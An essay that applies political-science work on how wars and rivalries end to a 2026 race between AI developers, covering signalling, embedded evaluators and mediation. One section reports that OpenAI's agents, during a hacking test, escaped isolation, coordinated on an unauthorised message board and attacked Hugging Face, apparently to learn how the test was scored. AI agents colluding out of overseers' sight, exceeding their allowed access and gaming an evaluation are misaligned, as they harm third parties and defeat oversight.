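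Wars also differ greatly in how much killing it takes to end them. In *Logics of War*, Weisiger (2013) sorts the interstate wars of the past two centuries by whether they lasted more than a year and by intensity, the rate at which people died in battle.

| Kind of war | Examples | Share of wars | Share of battle deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, low intensity | Falklands, Kosovo | 43% | 2% |
| Short, high intensity | Persian Gulf | 29% | 3% |
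| Long, low intensity | Vietnam | 18% | 9% |
| Long, high intensity | World wars, Iran–Iraq | 10% | 86% |

The median war lasted about four months. Weisiger attributes long, intense wars mainly to commitment problems, and he finds that wars are harder to settle if the balance of power was shifting quickly before they began. A leader who expects a quick settlement because the typical war is short could be badly wrong about a war that began in distrust.

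### Fighting as a way of learning

In *Paradigm Shift*, Lake and Wan (2025) describe how scholars came to see war as a failure of bargaining rather than a pursuit of victory. Wagner (2000) argues in *Bargaining and War* that states keep bargaining after the fighting starts. Wagner observes that nearly all wars end because the states agree to stop, so a theory of war must allow for a settlement at any point.

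On this view, a battle is partly a source of information. Suppose a general thinks his enemy is equally likely to be strong, in which case the general will win 30% of their battles, or weak, in which case he will win 70%. After one defeat, he should put the chance that the enemy is strong at 70%, and after three defeats in a row, at about 93%. If the enemy's own estimate was right all along, the two now nearly agree and can negotiate on that basis.

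*The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev 2003) models two states that take turns proposing how to divide a benefit. Whenever one refuses an offer, they fight a battle over a single military objective. If both know the odds, the state that receives the first offer accepts it and they don't fight. But if one state is unsure how strong its opponent is, it may do better by starting with a low offer that only a weak opponent would accept. A strong opponent refuses and fights. Both states lose something by fighting, but the fight persuades the uncertain state to offer more.

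The states in this model learn from offers as well as battles. Nobody can fake the result of a battle, but it depends partly on luck. An offer is deliberate and can reveal more, although a weak state can bluff by refusing reasonable terms. Slantchev thought offers were more informative than battles, and suggested that this is one reason governments avoid talks until after an armistice. His proof contained a mistake. Slantchev (2006), a correction to the article, shows that a moderately strong state, if patient enough, may not reveal itself by making a reasonable offer. It may instead make demands that it knows the other side will refuse, and wait for something better.

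In Slantchev's account, fighting stops once the two sides agree on how likely each outcome is, even if they don't agree on who would win. A state that would probably win may still settle, because its losses from fighting on would be too great. A weak state may even start a war it expects to lose, hoping that a stronger enemy that overestimates it will make concessions to end the war early.

The Gulf War of 1991 is one of Weisiger's examples of a war that ended this way. Iraq and its opponents had disagreed about their relative strength or resolve. Iraq learned from the fighting that it had been mistaken, and it soon made the concessions a settlement required. The United States also had limited aims. It wanted to reduce the threat Iraq posed to its neighbours, but it did not drive deep into the country or try directly to topple Saddam Hussein.

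Other researchers doubt that enemies usually learn so smoothly. In *Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?*, Langlois and Langlois (2011) model a war in which the two sides can make offers at any moment instead of taking turns. The two sides then no longer make gradual concessions. Each holds an extreme position until much of the war is over, hoping the other will give in.

Fearon has a different explanation for why enemies can fight for months without making a serious offer. Suppose a government doesn't know whether a rebel group is weak or too strong to eliminate. If the rebels accept modest terms that only a weak group would take, they reveal that they are weak, and the government can then cut the offer. An offer large enough to compensate them for this risk would also tempt strong rebels to accept it and then go back to war. So the government makes offers it knows the rebels will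 refuse, and fights until their survival convinces it that they are strong. Fearon calls this a ratchet effect.

Slantchev's model avoids that difficulty by assuming that both sides will keep whatever deal they reach. He acknowledges this and notes that the prospect of further demands could only make a settlement harder. Powell points out that learning is also a poor explanation for very long wars. Leventoğlu and Slantchev doubt that enemies who fight almost constantly need many years to discover how strong they are.

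### Fighting on because of distrust

In *How Wars End*, the political scientist Dan Reiter examines more than twenty cases in which states had to decide whether to stop fighting. He argues that they consider the enemy's strength and resolve, as well as whether the enemy would keep a peace agreement. A state that fears betrayal enough may fight on despite rising losses and poor odds, seeking a victory that leaves the enemy unable to betray it.

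In his summary of the book for the website Rorotoko, Reiter describes Britain's position in May 1940. France was falling, the Soviet Union was on Germany's side, and the United States was far from entering the war. Lord Halifax and others urged Winston Churchill to negotiate. Churchill refused because he thought Hitler would demand the navy and the colonies, which would leave Britain at Germany's mercy. The Finns had faced the same problem the year before, when Stalin demanded islands from them.

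From January 1943 the Allies demanded unconditional surrender. Fearon thinks they did so largely because they did not believe a deal with Hitler would hold. Total victory solved the problem, since it let them occupy Germany and replace its government. Slantchev mentions another motive, the fear that anything less might split the Western Allies from the Soviet Union.

Weisiger also explains how the distrust became so complete. Nazi ideology had led Hitler to believe that Germany would decline irreversibly unless it took most of Eastern Europe. The Allies did not share this view and had no intention of doing what he feared. They concluded that Germany was aggressive by nature, and that only thorough reform of its government and society would bring lasting peace. Weisiger finds the same sequence in other very destructive wars. One side attacks out of fear, and the other, knowing it had not planned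 what the attacker feared, takes the stated fear for an excuse and stops negotiating. An American attempt to lock in a lead over China could have a similar effect if Chinese leaders had not been planning to take that lead themselves.

Distrust can also be mistaken. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq and overthrew Saddam Hussein, partly because it did not believe his assurances about weapons of mass destruction. He turned out to have none. According to Weisiger, he apparently saw no way to prove this without looking weak to Iran. Fearon believes Saddam also feared that inspectors with enough access to satisfy Washington would help it undermine his regime. An AI developer might similarly hesitate to prove that it was keeping an agreement if the proof would expose its weaknesses to competitors.

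A war that began because one side feared decline can still end in a settlement. Sometimes the declining side wins enough to remove the danger, as Germany did in 1918 when Russia gave up Finland, the Baltic states, Poland, Belarus and Ukraine. It may also lose so often that it gives up hope of preventing the decline. Weisiger also considers the possibility that the decline happens during the war, for example because the enemy acquires the nuclear weapons that the war was supposed to keep it from getting.

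The worked example of the leader and the follower shows why this last possibility can lead to peace. Once the leader's chance of winning has fallen to 0.3 and stopped changing, any lasting division that gives the leader between 0.2 and 0.4 of the prize suits both sides. An AI developer that has already lost its lead may therefore reach an agreement more easily than one that is about to lose its lead.

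What a state learns by fighting can also prolong a war if it distrusts its enemy. *Information, Commitment, and War* (Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba, 2011) analyses a model with both private information and shifting power. As fighting makes a state surer that its enemy will grow unacceptably strong, the state raises its war aims, so a settlement can become less likely the longer the war lasts.

### How destruction can make peace credible

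Leventoğlu and Slantchev explain how a war caused by distrust can end in an agreement even though both sides could continue. In their model, two sides with their own resources fight over a prize. At the start of each round, they can agree to divide the prize and all their resources. Each then decides whether to attack, without knowing what the other will do. The war ends if neither attacks. Otherwise, they fight a battle that destroys some of both sides' resources and may cause one side to collapse, leaving everything to the other. A side that attacks while its opponent stands by cannot collapse in that battle, so each is tempted to sign an agreement and break it at once. Each side already knows the other's strength, so neither has anything to learn about it.

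In their main example, each side starts with 30, the prize is worth 12, and a battle costs each side 1. A battle has an 18% chance of ending in one side's collapse. After eleven battles, 50 is left, and an equal division would give each side 25. But a side that breaks the agreement has an 18% chance of winning everything, which is 48 after the cost of the battle. If the attack fails, the two can make peace in the next round with 24 each. Breaking the agreement is therefore worth

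0.18 × 48 + 0.82 × 24 = 28.32

which is more than 25, so they fight a twelfth battle.

Now 48 is left, and each side can have 24. A surprise attack still has an 18% chance of winning everything, which would now be 46. But after a failed attack, the two would have to fight another six battles before peace became possible again, and that prospect is worth only 19.13 to each of them. Breaking the agreement is now worth

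0.18 × 46 + 0.82 × 19.13 = 23.97

which is slightly less than 24, so the peace holds.

The agreement fails after eleven battles because cheating carries little risk. Each side knows that if its attack doesn't succeed, the other will want to make peace in the next round. After twelve battles, a broken agreement would lead to a much longer war, which deters both sides from cheating.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev give two reasons why peace takes twelve battles. In the first five rounds, so much is at stake that a surprise attack would be worthwhile even if it led to a war to the finish. From the sixth round on, the threat of a war to the finish would deter an attack if it were credible, but neither side believes it, because both know they would make peace in the thirteenth round. So they fight another seven battles that a credible threat would have prevented. Destruction eventually solves the problem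 by reducing what a successful attack can win, until a smaller threat that both sides can believe is enough to deter one.

If the two sides fail to make peace after 12 battles, the next opportunities come after 19, 23, 26 and 28. The gaps shorten as both sides approach exhaustion. Either side could still win the next battle, so these opportunities don't depend on a stalemate.

Each side is left with 24, although it started with 30 and could have kept all 30 by giving up the prize. Neither has miscalculated. Neither could recover what it had lost in earlier battles, and at each point one more battle seemed worth the risk. Richer opponents fight for longer. If each had started with 35, they would have fought 17 battles before making peace.

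The example has a weakness as an explanation of why most wars end in settlements. Both sides must survive twelve battles to reach a settlement, and the probability of that is only 0.82¹², or about 9%. Otherwise one side wins outright. The result depends heavily on how decisive each battle is. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in slides for an earlier version of *The Armed Peace*, vary this while keeping the resources and the prize the same. The last column below follows from their figures.

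| Chance that a battle ends in collapse | Result | Probability that both sides survive to make peace |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Immediate peace | 100% |
| 10% | Peace after 4 battles | 66% |
| 18% | Peace after 12 battles | 9% |
| 30% | War to the finish | No peace |

Fearon thinks the model relies on strong assumptions about the technology of war, in particular that a successful first strike brings total victory. He adds that it can't explain wars in which the two sides seem to have settled because of what they learned.

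### What AI developers learn by racing

Both sides learn something from a battle whether or not they want to. AI developers have more control over what their rivals learn, because they choose which models to release and when. A released model shows that its developer is at least that capable, but the developer may have a stronger one that it uses only internally. A company that has released nothing for months may be in trouble or far ahead. Rivals who can't tell which may assume it is far ahead and speed up.

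Releases are therefore more like the offers in Slantchev's model than the battles, and years of racing may do little to make rivals' expectations converge. Embedded evaluators could help if they were allowed to compare companies' internal models and share their findings with the other companies. Slantchev expects weak states to resist this kind of openness and strong states to welcome it, because their opponents will then offer them better terms. But a leading AI developer might also want to hide its strength. By Wolford and colleagues' reasoning, rivals might become less willing to settle if they learned that it was about to move much further ahead.

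Fearon's ratchet effect could also arise in negotiations between developers. If one developer readily accepts a strict limit, the others may infer that it was afraid of falling behind, or that it thinks an accident is more likely than they had assumed. They can then demand further concessions. A developer that expects this may reject a limit it would be happy with.

### What victory would require

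In Reiter's account, total victory removes distrust because the winner can annex the loser, occupy its territory or change its government. Building the best model does none of these things to rival developers, so they can try again. If one goes bankrupt, its competitors or a new company can buy its chips and hire its engineers. The losers may even be more capable than they were at the start, since they have been improving their own models.

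To end the contest for good, the winner would have to prevent others from building equally powerful systems later. It might buy its competitors, get a government to ban them, or use its AI to disable theirs. American courts and legislators could stop an American company from doing most of this to another, but they could not protect a Chinese developer, and an attempt to cripple China's AI industry by force might start an actual war. A developer that expects to end the contest by winning the race therefore needs a plan to stop its rivals from catching up, which may be much more dangerous than the race itself.

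### What exhaustion would mean

An AI developer would be exhausted if it could no longer pay for the next generation of models, or could not get the chips or electricity to train them. The prospects for an agreement depend on whether this happens to one developer or to all of them. In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model, peace is easiest when both sides could keep fighting for about the same time. If one side can fight only one more battle and the stakes are high, the other prefers to fight on and defeat it. A rival's financial trouble would similarly give the remaining developers a reason to keep going. An electricity shortage that affected all developers equally would be a better basis for an agreement.

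The companies did not cite exhaustion as their reason for wanting to slow down in September 2026. Anthropic's planned share sale would raise capital and let it race for longer. It would also require the company to publish accounts, so rivals could better judge how long its money would last. OpenAI postponed its own sale, which delayed that source of capital but kept its finances more private.

Racing also differs from war in that it can make both sides richer. Armies consume resources, but a successful model earns money that can pay for the next one. Suppose that each side in Leventoğlu and Slantchev's example has 24, and that its resources grow by 1 every round whether it races or keeps an agreement. Racing costs nothing extra. A side that keeps the agreement then has 25 at the end of the round. If it secretly races instead, with the same 18% chance of winning everything, it can expect

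0.18 × 50 + 0.82 × 25 = 29.5

and the gain from cheating increases as the two sides grow. In war, destruction eventually makes cheating unprofitable. Here there is no such process, and the two could race indefinitely without getting any closer to an agreement.

The danger of racing could deter cheating in place of the losses from fighting. If racing for one round also had about a 15% chance of ruining both sides, and ruin counted as zero, cheating would no longer be worthwhile. If a round had only a 1% chance of being decisive, about a 1% chance of ruin would be enough. A promise is credible in this example only if the chance of ruin is roughly as large as the chance that cheating wins the whole contest.

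Several companies have stayed near the frontier through many new releases, which suggests that a single round has rarely been decisive. If self-improving AI made each round more decisive, cheating would stay unattractive only if the danger also rose, which is another reason to seek an agreement early.

A growing danger is harder to notice than the cost of a war. Generals can count their losses after each battle, but developers who have raced for a year without a disaster may decide that the danger was never very large. Incidents that stop short of disaster can correct this impression, as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents seems to have done for Amodei.

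Developers who agree to slow down would also need a credible response to cheating. Their most obvious threat is to resume racing, but that won't deter a cheat who expects everyone to resume negotiating a month later. The public statements of September 2026 may have made this problem worse, because rivals now know how much each company says it wants a slowdown. The companies could agree in advance that any breach would suspend the limits for two years. But after a breach they would probably all want to shorten the suspension, and a developer that foresaw this would be less afraid to cheat.

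## How long rivalries end

A peace treaty can end a war but leave the two sides enemies. India and Pakistan fought in 1947, 1965, 1971 and 1999 and signed agreements at Tashkent in 1966 and Simla in 1972, yet each still prepares for war with the other. Political scientists call this a rivalry, a relationship in which two parties treat each other as threats and clash repeatedly over a long period. Rivals account for about two thirds of the disputes and wars between states, according to figures cited in *Perceptions of Rivalry*. AI developers would also keep competing after signing an agreement, so research on how enemies stop expecting the worst of each other is relevant to them.

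### Identifying a rivalry

Diehl and Goertz, in *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, count 1,166 rivalries since 1816 and class 63 of them as enduring, including those between the United States and the Soviet Union and between Israel and its Arab neighbours. A rivalry usually counts as enduring if it involves at least six militarised disputes (threats or uses of force) over at least twenty years. Scholars who count disputes typically treat a rivalry as over after about ten years without a new one. Others read diplomatic history to find out whom leaders regarded as enemies. Lists of serious rivalries range from 34 to 290 entries, depending on the definition.

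The date a rivalry ends also depends on how rivalry is defined. Ten quiet years may mean that two states have reconciled, or only that each is deterring the other. In *Security, bargaining, and the end of interstate rivalry* (1996), the political scientist Scott Bennett therefore counts a rivalry as over when the two sides have settled their important differences and stopped threatening each other militarily. Under this definition, a treaty between India and Pakistan that ended the fighting but left Kashmir in dispute would not end their rivalry.

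### What seems to end them

Diehl and Goertz think that rivalries are stable for long periods and change only after a political shock, such as a world war, a revolution or the collapse of an empire. A shock disrupts the habits and interests that keep the hostility going. They regard such a shock as nearly necessary for a rivalry to end, but not sufficient.

It is hard to know how much this shows, because shocks are common. Suppose shocks hit a given pair of states at random, once every five years on average. There would then be an 86% chance of at least one shock in the ten years before any given date, so most rivalries would end "after a shock" even if shocks had no effect. Gordell and Volgy, in *Political shocks in foreign policy and international politics*, use a stricter test. They separate potential shocks from actual ones and look for a sharp break from earlier patterns, which rules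 out dramatic events that change nothing.

Shocks can also make a rivalry worse. Lee, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Disasters and the Dynamics of Interstate Rivalry* that natural disasters are more likely to increase conflict between rivals than to reconcile them, partly because a government in trouble at home may want a foreign enemy to blame.

In *Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration* (1998), Bennett tested several explanations together on 63 enduring rivalries. He found that domestic politics and the importance of the disputed issue were the most likely causes of a rivalry's end. His results for shocks and for security concerns depended on how he measured them. In his 1996 study of rivalries from 1816 to 1988, rivals were more likely to settle when they faced an outside military threat and when the issue between them mattered less. Neither the balance of power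 nor whether the two had fought a war affected how long the rivalry lasted. Because there are so few cases and so many possible causes, these findings are a better guide to the direction of each effect than to its size.

Bennett also found that a rivalry becomes more likely to end the longer it has gone on. This may be less encouraging than it sounds, because if a rivalry's length is measured from the first dispute, no enduring rivalry can end in its early years. It would not have lasted long enough to qualify as enduring.

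The finding about outside threats is hard to apply to AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have common competitors in China's developers, but that competition gives them a reason to speed up. A common threat would help them slow down only if the threat were AI itself.

In *How rivalries end*, Rasler, Thompson and Ganguly (2013) combine these explanations into a sequence. A shock leads one side to revise its expectations of the other and make a conciliatory move. The other side has to reciprocate, and both then have to reinforce the change with further steps, or the old expectations return. The process can stop at any stage, which would explain why so many shocks fail to end a rivalry.

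### Concessions that an untrustworthy rival would not make

The side that moves first risks being exploited. Kydd (2000) asks how that side could show it is trustworthy. He assumes that a trustworthy state likes mutual cooperation best, while an untrustworthy one would rather exploit a rival that cooperates. Both would say they are trustworthy, but a concession can tell them apart if it is too big a sacrifice for an untrustworthy state to make as a trick and still safe enough for a trustworthy state to risk.

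*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) turned Kydd's model into a game played for money. In the main round, a trustworthy player earned $1 if both players cooperated, 67 cents for cheating a partner who cooperated, 33 cents if both cheated, and nothing if only the partner cheated. An untrustworthy player earned $1 for cheating a cooperative partner and 67 cents for mutual cooperation. With these payoffs, a trustworthy player should cooperate in the main round only if the partner is at least 50% likely to be trustworthy.

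A preliminary round precedes the main one and has the same payoffs, scaled up or down. Suppose each player thinks there is a one-third chance that the other is trustworthy. An untrustworthy player could cooperate in the preliminary round to win the other's trust, then cheat in the main one. With these payoffs, that is worthwhile only if the preliminary stakes are less than two thirds of the main ones. A trustworthy player will risk cooperating as long as the preliminary stakes are less than twice the main ones. Between those limits, cooperating in the preliminary round proves that a player is trustworthy.

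The range narrows quickly as trust falls. If each player starts with only 10% trust, the preliminary stakes must be between 20% and 25% of the main ones. Some range always remains, so Kydd thinks trustworthy states can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But a government would have to know its rival's priorities very well to choose a concession of the right size.

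Yoder and Haynes ran the game with 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. When the preliminary stakes were a fifth of the main ones, trustworthy players made up less than 60% of those who cooperated. When the preliminary stakes were twice the main ones, the share was nearly 85%, so costly concessions were indeed more informative. But when initial trust was one third, pairs of trustworthy players still failed to cooperate in 60–80% of cases, even at medium stakes. Students playing for a dollar differ from governments, but they knew the rules and the odds, which governments do not.

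The players in Kydd's model also keep the same motives throughout, so the model leaves out the commitment problem. A concession that requires a sacrifice can show rivals that a developer wants a slowdown now. It is much weaker evidence of what the developer will want after catching up, unless it also limits what the developer can do later.

### Argentina and Brazil

In the 1970s Argentina and Brazil were each building nuclear industries that might have eventually produced a bomb. Both had military governments, and neither had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They had not fought a war since 1852 and would barely qualify as rivals if judged by recent clashes, but each country's military still planned for war with the other.

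The first step was to settle a dispute about water. Brazil and Paraguay were building the huge Itaipu dam on the Paraná river, upstream of Argentina, which feared for its own dams and ports. The three countries agreed on water levels in October 1979. Argentina had nearly gone to war with Chile the previous December, so it had good reason to want one fewer enemy. In 1980 Argentina and Brazil signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation. These events fit Bennett's findings on outside threats and disputed issues. They also show that democracy cannot be the whole explanation, since the military still ruled both countries.

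The shock came in 1982, when Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands and Britain retook them. Brazil supported Argentina's claim to the islands and represented its interests in London during the war. The defeat discredited the Argentine junta. An elected president, Raúl Alfonsín, took office in December 1983, and Brazil got a civilian president, José Sarney, in 1985.

The two governments then began to reveal their secret nuclear work to each other. Argentina informed Brazil's president before it announced in November 1983 that it could enrich uranium, a step towards either reactor fuel or a bomb. In 1987 Alfonsín took Sarney to see the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. Brazil told Argentina in advance about its own enrichment announcement that year, and in 1988 Alfonsín visited the Brazilian plant. A country that meant to build a bomb in secret would have had little reason to offer such tours.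 Each visit also revealed only a little, so neither side risked much if the other did not reciprocate.

In November 1990 the two countries' new presidents, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, formally renounced nuclear explosives. In July 1991 the countries created a joint inspection agency, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). ABACC sends inspectors from each country to check the other's plants. An agreement that December brought in the International Atomic Energy Agency as well. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

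Debt and foreign restrictions on nuclear technology also made both programmes harder to sustain, so nobody can say how much the visits alone achieved. The joint inspectors arrived eleven years after the first nuclear agreement, when most of the suspicion had gone. The two countries could take that long because neither was about to gain a decisive lead. They also gave up only the bomb and kept their nuclear power industries, whereas an AI company that slows down holds back the product it sells.

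### The end of the Cold War rivalry

By the 1980s the Soviet Union was the declining side, but nuclear weapons ruled out a preventive war. In Powell's formula, no shift in power causes a war if fighting would destroy at least half of what the two sides are competing for, and a nuclear war would have destroyed more.

Trust was very low when Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. Officials around President Reagan believed that the Soviet Union had broken every arms agreement it had signed. Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. American officials dismissed the offer as propaganda, noting that the Soviet Union had just finished a round of tests. By Kydd's reasoning, they were right to be unimpressed, because the Soviet Union gave up very little by halting at that moment.

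Gorbachev's changes at home were more persuasive. In December 1986 he released the physicist Andrei Sakharov, the best-known Soviet dissident, from internal exile. Exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from about 1,000 in 1986 to 80,000 in 1988. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Sakharov's release had affected some of Gorbachev's harshest critics. The United States could do little to exploit these reforms, so Gorbachev could make them before he trusted Reagan.

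Larger military concessions came next. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each country admitted the other's inspectors. Kydd regards the treaty as the first important costly signal. In May 1988 Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan. That December, Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 men, and he asked for nothing in return. In 1989 he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

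Reagan had changed his mind by mid-1988, when he said in Red Square that his talk of an evil empire belonged to "another time, another era". But his successor, George H. W. Bush, spent the first months of 1989 reviewing policy before responding to Gorbachev. A state may have to make several concessions to convince a rival, and may have to do so again when the rival's leader changes.

Bowen's *Getting Your Message Across* (2021) examines nine Soviet attempts at reassurance and finds that American policymakers believed the ones in which Soviet leaders risked their own political position. A gesture is less convincing when the leader can shift the harm from its failure onto the population.

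Gorbachev's army cuts eased the commitment problem even if he was insincere, because a successor could not easily have put the tanks back in central Europe. They are weaker evidence of his intentions, since the Soviet Union was running out of money and he may have had to cut the army anyway.

### Did the attack on Hugging Face work as a shock?

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei called the economic damage minimal, but he worried that a more capable swarm with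 the same faults could take over "the entire internet" within 6–12 months.

The attack clearly affected what some leaders said. Amodei asked every developer to act as if it had happened to them. But his other reason for slowing down, the acceleration of AI progress, would have worried him anyway. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, link the growing public fear to a third event, the September resignation of an Anthropic employee who gave a dire warning about AI. Because the three causes came so close together, nobody can tell what effect the attack would have had alone.

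The clearest change in conduct by December was in oversight. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They started after the attack but a month before Amodei's essay. Their work was partly a continuation, since Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions several METR reviews over the previous year. It also says that companies signing the White House accord had pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

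There is no comparable sign of a change in speed. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the period that estimate is based on was before September, so it can't show whether Anthropic slowed down afterwards. Under Gordell and Volgy's stricter test, the attack still counted as a potential shock rather than an actual one.

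Developers also learned more from the attack about AI agents than about each other. It may have brought a deal closer by making the danger of ruin easier to believe in, but it gave Anthropic no new reason to expect OpenAI to keep an agreement. A competitor whose agents had just escaped its control might even seem less reliable.

### Evaluators and a delayed share sale as signals

By Kydd's test, Anthropic's offer of embedded evaluators is reassuring only if a company that meant to exploit its rivals' restraint would not have made it too. The offer did have drawbacks for Anthropic, and a company with a lot to hide would not want outsiders reading its private reports. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the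 company's early warning threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes another awkward result. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR could read, said that exceeding a factor of 2 was plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, the details could help competitors move faster. That motive is reasonable, but the redactions mean that rivals have to take METR's word for its conclusions, whereas Argentina sends its own people into Brazil's plants.

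Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's word is not enough, because its staff have close social ties to AI companies, it has too few people, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. The team inside Anthropic amounted to about two and a half full-time people. However, METR took no payment for the work, and its report on the redactions suggests that it was willing to embarrass Anthropic. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, rivals would notice and draw conclusions from it.

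The offer also served Anthropic's interests. Amodei wants governments to require the same of other frontier developers, some of which may find it more burdensome than Anthropic does. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. That is a serious cost if they spend it, but Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so the partnership may bring Anthropic customers.

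How much the offer should reassure a rival depends on how likely an untrustworthy company would have been to make it. Suppose a rival starts with one-third trust in Anthropic and thinks that a trustworthy company would invite evaluators 90% of the time. If an untrustworthy company would do so 60% of the time, trust rises only to 43%, below the 50% needed for cooperation in Yoder and Haynes's game. If it would do so only 30% of the time, trust rises to 60%. For a promise to slow down, the first case seems closer to the truth, because a company can be open about its safety work while intending to race as fast as it can. METR's findings on Anthropic's speed were compatible with that.

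OpenAI's decision not to sell shares in 2026 is even weaker evidence. Investors had expected a blockbuster sale, so Altman risked disappointing people whose support he needs, and Bowen found that kind of personal risk persuasive in Soviet leaders. But *Why OpenAI Paused Its IPO* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) gives mounting losses, enormous computing costs and volatile valuations as further reasons to wait. If the market was unattractive anyway, OpenAI gave up little by waiting. The decision also lapses at the end of the year, and in the meantime OpenAI can raise money privately and train models as fast as before.

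A leading developer could make a concession closer to Gorbachev's troop cuts by taking a large share of its chips out of training and letting its rivals count them. An insincere company would be reluctant to do that, and the cut would limit what the developer could do if it later changed its mind. But Gorbachev could give up half a million soldiers because he still had enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack. An AI company that gave up its lead would have no comparable protection.

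## What mediators can and cannot do

Amodei also asked the US government to mediate safety talks among AI companies, "or at least enable" them, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Researchers have had plenty of cases of mediation between states to study, since about 30% of international crises between 1918 and 1996 had a mediator at some point.

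Mediators carry information between the sides, draft terms, and use rewards or threats (leverage). Researchers usually call these jobs facilitation, formulation and manipulation (Beardsley 2013, *Using the Right Tool for the Job*). One mediator may do all three.

Mediators can help by carrying information when the sides disagree about their prospects. In the lawsuit against the builder, a retired judge who had spoken to the woman's secret witness could tell the man he was going to lose without naming the witness. Beardsley thinks mediators often struggle with this, because they may know nothing that the sides don't, and the sides may not believe them if they do.

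A mediator can help by drafting terms when each side is afraid to make the first offer. Under Fearon's ratchet effect, a developer that readily accepts a strict limit looks weak and invites further demands. A mediator can propose the same limit to every developer in private and announce the answers only if all of them accept.

A commitment problem is harder to mediate. In the worked example, the best deal the follower can credibly offer is worth 4.6 to the leader, but the leader can get 6 by locking in. Both sides already know this, so a mediator who only carries information between them won't change the outcome. Better terms might help, such as a limit that spreads the shift in power over four years. If nothing can slow the shift, someone has to make up the leader's shortfall of 1.4.

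If the mediator makes that payment at once, the leader can take the money and race anyway. A promise of about 1.56 next year (1.4 plus an allowance for the delay) would give the leader a reason to wait, if the leader believed it. But by next year the leader will be too weak to gain from racing, so the mediator could keep the money without endangering the deal. A leader that foresees this won't wait. The mediator therefore has its own commitment problem, unless it deposits the money where it can't take it back.

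### When the sides are ready to talk

Good terms achieve little if the sides aren't ready to consider them. Zartman argues in *Ripeness* (2000) that serious negotiations begin only when both sides believe they are in a "mutually hurting stalemate", a conflict that is painful for both and that neither can win by escalating. Both must also think a negotiated way out is possible. A recent or approaching catastrophe can add urgency. Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee success.

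El Salvador is one of his examples. In November 1989 the rebels launched their largest offensive of the war and entered the capital. The offensive did not set off a popular uprising, but the army failed to crush the rebels. Alvaro de Soto, the UN's mediator, later wrote that this was when people could seriously envisage a negotiation.

Critics call the theory circular, because observers tend to recognise a ripe moment only after talks have succeeded. Zartman replies that researchers can look for one beforehand, in leaders' statements that they can't win, can't bear the damage and could make a deal with the other side. But he admits that the theory can't predict when a side will stop trying to break the stalemate and start looking for a way out. Much of his evidence also comes from the memoirs of diplomats like de Soto, who already knew how the talks had ended. Judging ripeness at the time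 is harder. In June 1991 the American secretary of state, James Baker, visited Belgrade and decided that Yugoslavia's leaders did not yet feel enough danger to talk seriously. Richard Holbrooke, who later negotiated the end of the Bosnian war, called this "a crucial misreading".

Zartman also describes ripeness as a moment when "the upper hand slips and the lower hand rises". In Powell's theory that moment is dangerous, because a side that is losing its lead may want to lock in its advantage while it can. The two views are compatible only if that side can no longer do so, as Zartman's stalemate requires.

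AI developers don't seem to have reached a painful stalemate. Their leaders say the race is dangerous, and fear of a future catastrophe can be enough to start talks, as it was in South Africa in the early 1990s. But a developer that thinks its next model could give it an insurmountable lead is not in a stalemate. The US and Chinese governments may not agree that the race is painful. At the White House summit of 24 September, Xi Jinping urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

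### Why a friend may be more believable than a neutral

In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn General Galtieri that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In 1999, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while NATO was bombing Serbia. The Russians warned the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms.

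Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, attributes the difference to which side each mediator favoured. Haig sympathised with Britain, so he would have given the same warning even if Britain had been bluffing. Russia was friendly to Serbia, so it had no reason to frighten Serbia into a needless concession.

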